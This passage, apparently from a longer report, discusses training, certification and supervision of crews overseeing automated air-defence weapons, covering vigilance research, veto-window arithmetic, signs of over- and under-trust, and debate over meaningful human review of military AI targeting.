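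Crews also have to practise refusing automatic mode, operating the weapon by hand and returning it to automatic mode. The return deserves the most attention, because a misunderstood change of setting reportedly led to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. Before each change of setting in a drill, one operator could state what the weapon will do afterwards, and a second could check the answer. Regular practice by hand is supported by considerable evidence, cited by Hawley, that people who only monitor a system notice problems late and are slow to take over. The evidence for rehearsing the switch between modes comes from a single accident, and the two-person check is untested.

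Certification should cover the whole crew. Patriot's entry-level certificate, Table VIII, shows that a crew can handle routine situations, and people Hawley's team interviewed called it a "learners permit". A fuller test would include a wrong label, a failed data link and a mistaken senior officer, to see whether anyone objects. It could also check whether anyone calls "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Airlines have long used a similar approach, crew resource management, which teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge and to speak up. Its wide adoption, the Navy's research and the Gettysburg findings all support team training, but none measures how many mistaken shots it would prevent.

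A crew's certificate should also lapse. Israeli Patriot operators take periodic hands-on tests and come off alert duty automatically if they fail. American air traffic controllers must requalify when they move to another centre, though experienced controllers may do so faster. An air-defence crew could similarly requalify when it moves to a new theatre or when a key member leaves.

The last step is to repeat the training after every software change that affects what the system labels or when it fires. Kahn and colleagues recommend requalification where a technology calls for it. They contrast this with a 2023 update to Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company sent to two million cars with a written summary that drivers could ignore. Army crews completed the scheduled training for the PDB-6 test without reaching the required performance, so requalification should depend on how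 well a crew performs. The PDB-6 test shows that a course can fail to prepare people for new software, but it doesn't show that a tougher test of crews would solve the problem.

### Crew rotation and simulator time

If soldiers keep changing jobs, longer training greatly reduces the time they serve as qualified operators. Suppose an enlisted operator spends 4.5 months at school and then 24 months with a unit. If the operator qualifies after four months there, the unit gets 20 months of qualified service. If qualification takes two years, including school, the unit gets only 4.5 months, and the Army would need more than four times as many trainees to keep the same number of qualified operators.

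Extending the stay to 48 months would leave 28.5 months of qualified service even with the longer training. The 2006 report suggests copying Army aviation, where warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff and command posts. Air-defence operators would need a similar path, with enough pay and respect that they want to stay. The Army could also give trainees other useful work in the meantime, as Israel does.

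Simulator time is scarce too, and much of it can be wasted. Hawley and his co-authors saw many units let crews play through a scenario with little supervision or feedback, and thought people learned little from it. Good feedback takes staff. The air traffic control academy had about two instructors for each student, and an army would have to take people with comparable expertise from its operational crews. Crews also need new scenarios. If each is good for three uses, a crew that trains twice a week for 48 weeks needs 32 a year.

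Navies face similar limits. The official who defended the certification of ships also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. A captain who is short of sailors will find it hard to release a whole watch to train together, which is the training the Gettysburg lacked.

### Can staged failures breed under-trust?

A crew that sees the system fail in every exercise may stop believing it when it is right. Hawley recognises this danger and says that operators who supervise too closely can keep the automation from doing its job when many missiles arrive at once.

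Even modest under-trust matters in a raid. The sceptical operator in the earlier example rejected about 8 per cent of correct hostile labels, and the trusting one about 2 per cent. If ten missiles arrive and each decision is independent, the sceptical operator has a better than even chance of rejecting at least one correct label, compared with about one in five for the trusting operator. A training programme that made every trusting operator sceptical would protect friendly aircraft but let more missiles through.

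Instructors can reduce this risk by including many exercises in which the system makes no mistake, and some in which the right decision is to leave automatic mode on. They should score a crew as strictly for rejecting a correct label as for accepting a wrong one. Afterwards they should tell the crew how many errors they planted and how often the system errs in service, so that nobody mistakes the exercise's error rate for the real one. These measures follow from what calibrated trust means, but the Army reports contain no test of whether they work. A unit can check by measuring both kinds of mistake before the programme and again several months later.

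## Supervising the system in action

Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, it mostly watches. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) described this to the U.S. Army as a change from operator to supervisor. An operator works the system against one threat, or several in turn, while a supervisor manages a pool of missiles through a computer that handles the individual tracks.

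Hawley and colleagues list five functions of a supervisor, drawn from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Supervisors on watch spend nearly all their time monitoring. Monitoring helps only if they can recognise a mistake and intervene before the weapon fires.

### The work of a watch

At the start of a watch, the incoming supervisor needs to know the engagement mode, the weapons control status, whether the launchers are ready and whether anyone has set a hold. Because these act together, the supervisor should be able to work out from the combination what the weapon would do if a hostile track appeared in the next second.

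The next task is watching identifications. Nobody can check every track, so the supervisor should start with those where a wrong label could lead to a shot, such as a friendly jet flying home towards the ship or an airliner outside its usual corridor. Their identity is much easier to settle early. A jet flying at 250 metres per second is 75 kilometres away five minutes before it arrives, which leaves time for a radio call.

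Sensor faults are harder to notice because they often look like ordinary data. Supervisors can check for them by looking at aircraft whose identity is already certain. Suppose one friendly transponder in 20 fails, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of four known friendly aircraft are silent is then about 1 in 2,000, so if that happens, the supervisor should suspect the ship's own equipment. On the Gettysburg, this check might have exposed the IFF fault that nobody had mentioned to the new watch. Hawley and colleagues note that automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to act.

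When the system announces an engagement, the supervisor has to look for evidence that does not depend on the system's label for the target, such as a flight schedule, a second radar, a camera image or a voice on the radio. Commanders should decide beforehand what happens if the supervisor is still unsure when time runs out. It may be right to let the weapon fire at a track skimming the sea at missile speed, but the supervisor should stop the weapon if the track could be an airliner.

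To stop an engagement, the supervisor needs to know which control stops one shot and which stops them all. If a ship's system is tracking six incoming missiles and a friendly jet, stopping all fire saves the jet but leaves the ship undefended. The supervisor also needs authority to act without asking a superior, who may not reply in the time available to veto the shot.

### Attention in quiet and busy periods

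In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why airborne radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and a quarter or more after that.

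Hawley and colleagues cite later research that similarly found that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write entries without thinking about them. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) report in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* that Patriot operators in a theatre of war typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Crews seldom monitor the system for that long at home, so they get little practice at it.

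Mary Cummings, a former U.S. Navy pilot who studies how people supervise automation, and several colleagues tested longer watches in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and one of them did well by periodically switching his attention back to the task. Brief distraction may therefore be harmless if the operator can return to the task in time, but a missile crew might have only seconds to do so.

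An alarm can bring the operator's eyes back to the screen, but people who have only been monitoring are slow to work out what is happening. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that more reliable automation does more harm when it fails. Highly skilled operators regain their understanding of the situation faster, which is a reason to put them on quiet watches as well as busy ones.

A unit could replace the person at each console every half hour. This would require two qualified people for each post, and a 12-hour watch would have 23 handovers, at any of which the outgoing operator could forget to mention a fault. Longer spells with a thorough handover might be safer. The experiments on attention cannot settle this because they leave out the information lost at handovers.

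Too much work causes different mistakes. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance falls noticeably once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The participants were supervising their own missiles on the way to targets, so the figure of 16 doesn't transfer to air defence.

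Cummings argued against high levels of automation for such work in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She thought no decision aid could be perfectly reliable when conditions change quickly, and people might follow its wrong advice. This is a good argument for leaving the choice of a new target to a person who has several minutes, but it is much weaker for a gun defending against a missile five seconds away, because a person cannot make the decision in that time.

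### What worries Patriot crews

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier used cards to rank eight problems in supervising an automated system by how much they could harm a mission. A score of 8 meant the most harm.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
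| Not understanding one's own role | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks from conflicting information | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| One person doing two jobs | 2.8 |

Most soldiers ranked automation bias low among the problems. They said their training had stressed the consequences of a wrong shot so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's recommendation. The warrant officers who specialise in the system were more worried about it, and opinions varied more on this problem than on any other. The students in Skitka's experiment had a modest opinion of their automated aid and still followed it when it was wrong, so operators' confidence that they are immune is weak evidence that they are.

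The low ranking may also partly reflect how the researchers divided the problems. An operator who does not know that a fault can change a track's label has no reason to question the label. Drzymala and colleagues would count this both as poor understanding of the system and as a cause of automation bias. The interviews show what soldiers fear, and testing crews at their consoles might produce a different ranking.

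The soldiers saw doing two jobs as inevitable, since the officer in the control van sometimes has to take over the assistant's tasks. If a plan relies on two people to review engagements, only one may therefore be available during a raid. Drzymala and colleagues also found that evaluators often scored crews on outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and spared the friendly aircraft. A crew can do both by luck, so the researchers recommended scoring the supervisors' observable behaviour too.

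### Displays and handing over control

Designers have to decide how much a system should explain about itself and whether it may take over a task without asking. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested both choices at the Army laboratory where Ranes and colleagues had studied 17 aviators. This time 24 aviators, averaging almost 2,600 flight hours, did the same four kinds of task on a desktop computer. Software estimated their workload and, when it rose too high, either suggested handing over a task or took the task itself. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act.

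Each aviator did a ten-minute session in each of the four conditions. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked the aviators what was happening and what would happen next. The table gives average scores. Higher is better except for workload, which they rated out of 100.

| | Plain display, imposed handover | Plain display, suggested handover | Detailed display, imposed handover | Detailed display, suggested handover |
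|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Reported workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Suggested handovers were clearly associated with better understanding. This may be partly because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people who had made the switch themselves would remember more easily.

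The result for displays is much less certain. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the detailed display increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and made the aviators less able to predict events. Their averages appear to show the opposite for multitasking and prediction, and almost no difference in reported workload. They had reversed the sign of the multitasking score so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they may have later misread its direction. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is a poor reason to remove information from a weapon's display.

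Vogl and colleagues report that suggested handovers improved trust. Their questionnaire showed no reliable difference, so they relied mainly on eye movements, which showed that the aviators spent less time looking at the automated fuel-management task after suggested handovers. This may be sensible delegation in a cockpit simulation, but an air-defence supervisor who stops looking at automatically identified tracks might be complacent. Researchers cannot tell delegation from complacency by eye movements alone.

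The finding on handovers supports having a weapon system recommend automatic mode and letting the supervisor switch it on, if there is time. It also supports warning the crew before control returns to them. The experiment involved no weapon and no announced engagements, so it cannot show whether a crew would accept the recommendation during a raid.

### Six engagements in 30 seconds

Suppose a system announces six engagements at once and will fire in 30 seconds unless someone stops it. An operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one. The number that a crew can review is

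operators × (veto window ÷ time per engagement),

rounding the result in brackets down to a whole number. One operator can therefore review three of the six. The other three go ahead without anyone having judged them, although a supervisor was on duty throughout.

The next table adds two assumptions. One of the six engagements is a mistake, with each equally likely to be the mistaken one unless the system sorts them, and the reviewer recognises a mistake 80 per cent of the time, like the sceptical operator in the earlier example.

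| Arrangement | Engagements reviewed | Chance of stopping the mistaken shot |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 3 | 40% |
| One operator who needs 5 seconds to notice and get oriented | 2 | 27% |
| Two operators with tracks divided beforehand | 6 | 80% |
| Two operators who spend 2 extra seconds per track agreeing who takes it | 4 | 53% |
| One operator, two groups of three tracks, 15 seconds per group | 6 | Up to 80% |
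| One operator, with the most doubtful tracks first | 3 | 72% |
| One operator, with a 60-second window | 6 | 80% |

A second operator doubles the capacity only if the two have already divided the work, for example by direction. If they have to discuss each track, they can review only one more engagement than a single operator could, instead of three more. Even the figures for one operator may be optimistic. If the 70 per cent limit from the missile experiment applied here, an operator could work effectively for only 21 of the 30 seconds, which is enough for two engagements. That experiment measured much longer periods of work, so this is only a reason to plan with some margin.

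Grouping tracks saves time when several come from the same place at the same speed. But a friendly jet may be flying home near a group of missiles, and an operator judging the group as a whole could overlook it. If the operator notices the odd track in a group less than 40 per cent of the time, reviewing three tracks individually and leaving the rest unreviewed would be better. The computer should group tracks by their movement rather than by its own hostile label, since the operator is meant to check that label.

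Sorting the tracks takes almost no effort. The 72 per cent figure in the table depends on the system putting the mistaken track among the first three 90 per cent of the time. It could do this by listing first the tracks that most narrowly met its criteria. This would not help if the mistaken track met the criteria easily, as when a fault makes a friendly aircraft look exactly like a missile.

A slower default gives the operator more time but lets the attackers get closer. During the extra 30 seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 9 kilometres. In the earlier example of a missile crossing the horizon 90 seconds from the ship, an interceptor had to launch within 60 seconds to be useful. A 60-second window would use all of that time and leave none for a second shot. The system could instead fire first at the tracks that are most clearly missiles and delay firing only on those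 that might be aircraft.

Of these changes, only a longer window helps when the window is shorter than the time needed for one review. If a review takes 10 seconds and the window lasts 5, even 20 operators can't complete one. If ARI's estimate that real veto windows last a few seconds is right, a 30-second window is generous, and the crew has to do most of its checking before the system announces anything.

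### Signs of over-trust and under-trust

A commander can look for signs that a crew trusts the system too much or too little. Each sign can have a harmless explanation, so the commander should ask the crew about it before reprimanding them.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes for a long time | Over-trust: nobody is judging the engagements | The system has announced no wrong ones | Plant wrong engagements in an exercise |
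| Unread or silenced alerts | Over-trust: the crew assumes that all is well | Most alerts repeat a fault that the crew has already reported | Count how many alerts needed action |
| Automatic mode left on | Over-trust: nobody has reconsidered the setting | Orders require it, or an attack could come with very little warning | Ask the supervisor why it is on and when it should go off |
| Automatic mode switched off | Under-trust: the crew expects it to fail | Friendly aircraft are landing | Compare the log with the flight schedule |
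| Repeated manual checks of sound data | Under-trust: the crew doubts a working sensor | The sensor failed recently, or a trainee is practising | See whether the checks continue after the repair or the lesson |

An absence of vetoes is easy to misread. Suppose one announced engagement in 200 is wrong and a crew sees 20 announcements in a year. The chance that all 20 are correct is about 90 per cent, so even a good crew would usually have nothing to veto. Planting five errors in an exercise is far more informative, because a crew that catches 80 per cent of errors would miss all five only about once in 3,000 exercises.

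Operators who ignore alerts or switch them off may do so out of confusion more than trust. In interviews with Drzymala and colleagues, soldiers described this behavior as a sign that operators had lost track of which mode the system was in. If so, the remedy would be a clearer display or a lesson on the modes, since a warning against complacency would not tell operators what the alerts meant.

A commander who finds the automatic mode off should also check that someone is at the console, since nobody was at the one on the Stark. Several signs together are more convincing than one, especially if they persist after the harmless explanation no longer applies.

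### Does supervision survive in name only?

The problem of too many targets for too few reviewers is also part of a wider dispute about military AI. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief uses the war in Ukraine to argue that armed forces can keep a person in the loop even when useful review is no longer possible. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can find up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, and Ukrainian officials describe the system as a filter for human judgement. The piece raises the question of when exhausted analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" the system's recommendations.

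Witnesses raised a similar worry before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the U.S. Congress in September. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

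An army could have people review all 12,000 targets a week if it thought the work important enough, although Ukraine is very short of people. Spending one minute on each target would take 200 hours a week, or five analysts working 40 hours each, and spending ten minutes would take 50 analysts. Avengers also does not fire weapons. A target can usually wait for review, at the risk that it moves away, whereas an incoming missile cannot.

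Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that reviewers lose much of the time the machine saved if they repeat its work, but serve little purpose if they don't. It acknowledges that some reviewers catch errors the machine missed. Reviewers can also avoid this dilemma by checking information the machine did not use. Looking up whether a friendly helicopter is due to land takes much less time than reconstructing a radar track, and it may reveal a mistake by the machine. A supervisor who sees only the system's own data still faces the dilemma.

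The main reply is that people can exercise control through limits they set beforehand. The piece on Ukraine also makes this argument, using the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian drone designed to intercept Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. In a mass attack, more people could die if each intercept required approval than if the interceptors acted under rules set in advance. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* similarly describes automated air defences as working within narrow limits that a person has set. It contrasts them with AI that judges what to hit, and argues that governments should redesign oversight of that AI instead of abandoning it.

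The reply is convincing for Octopus if its limits actually exclude crewed aircraft, because its targets carry nobody and a supervisor could not review them one by one in a large raid. The reply is much less convincing for a system that chooses among buildings or vehicles, because far fewer of the relevant facts can be written as rules. Limits also fail in situations that nobody foresaw, as Patriot's did with the returning Tornado. Even when the limits are good, there is reason to keep a supervisor, who might catch such a case if given time and a second source of information.

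An experiment could show how much each form of control contributes. Testers would replay the same recorded raids, with friendly aircraft added, once with the limits alone and once with a supervisor as well. If the limits alone led to ten mistaken shots, a supervisor who reduced that to nine would be adding little, while one who reduced it to three would be preventing most of them. Testers would also have to count the missiles that got through because the supervisor stopped a correct shot. Repeating the test with two, six and twelve simultaneous engagements would show when review stops helping.

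A test cannot show how crews behave after months of real attacks, so armed forces also need records from actual use. These should include how long each review took, what evidence the reviewer opened and whether the decision changed. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

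The United States may be losing some of the data it would need to judge whether human review works. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that staff working on the problem had left or moved to other jobs, according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. If nobody can trace a mistaken attack back to the recommendation and review that preceded it, a count of approvals won't show whether reviewers checked the recommendations or just approved them.
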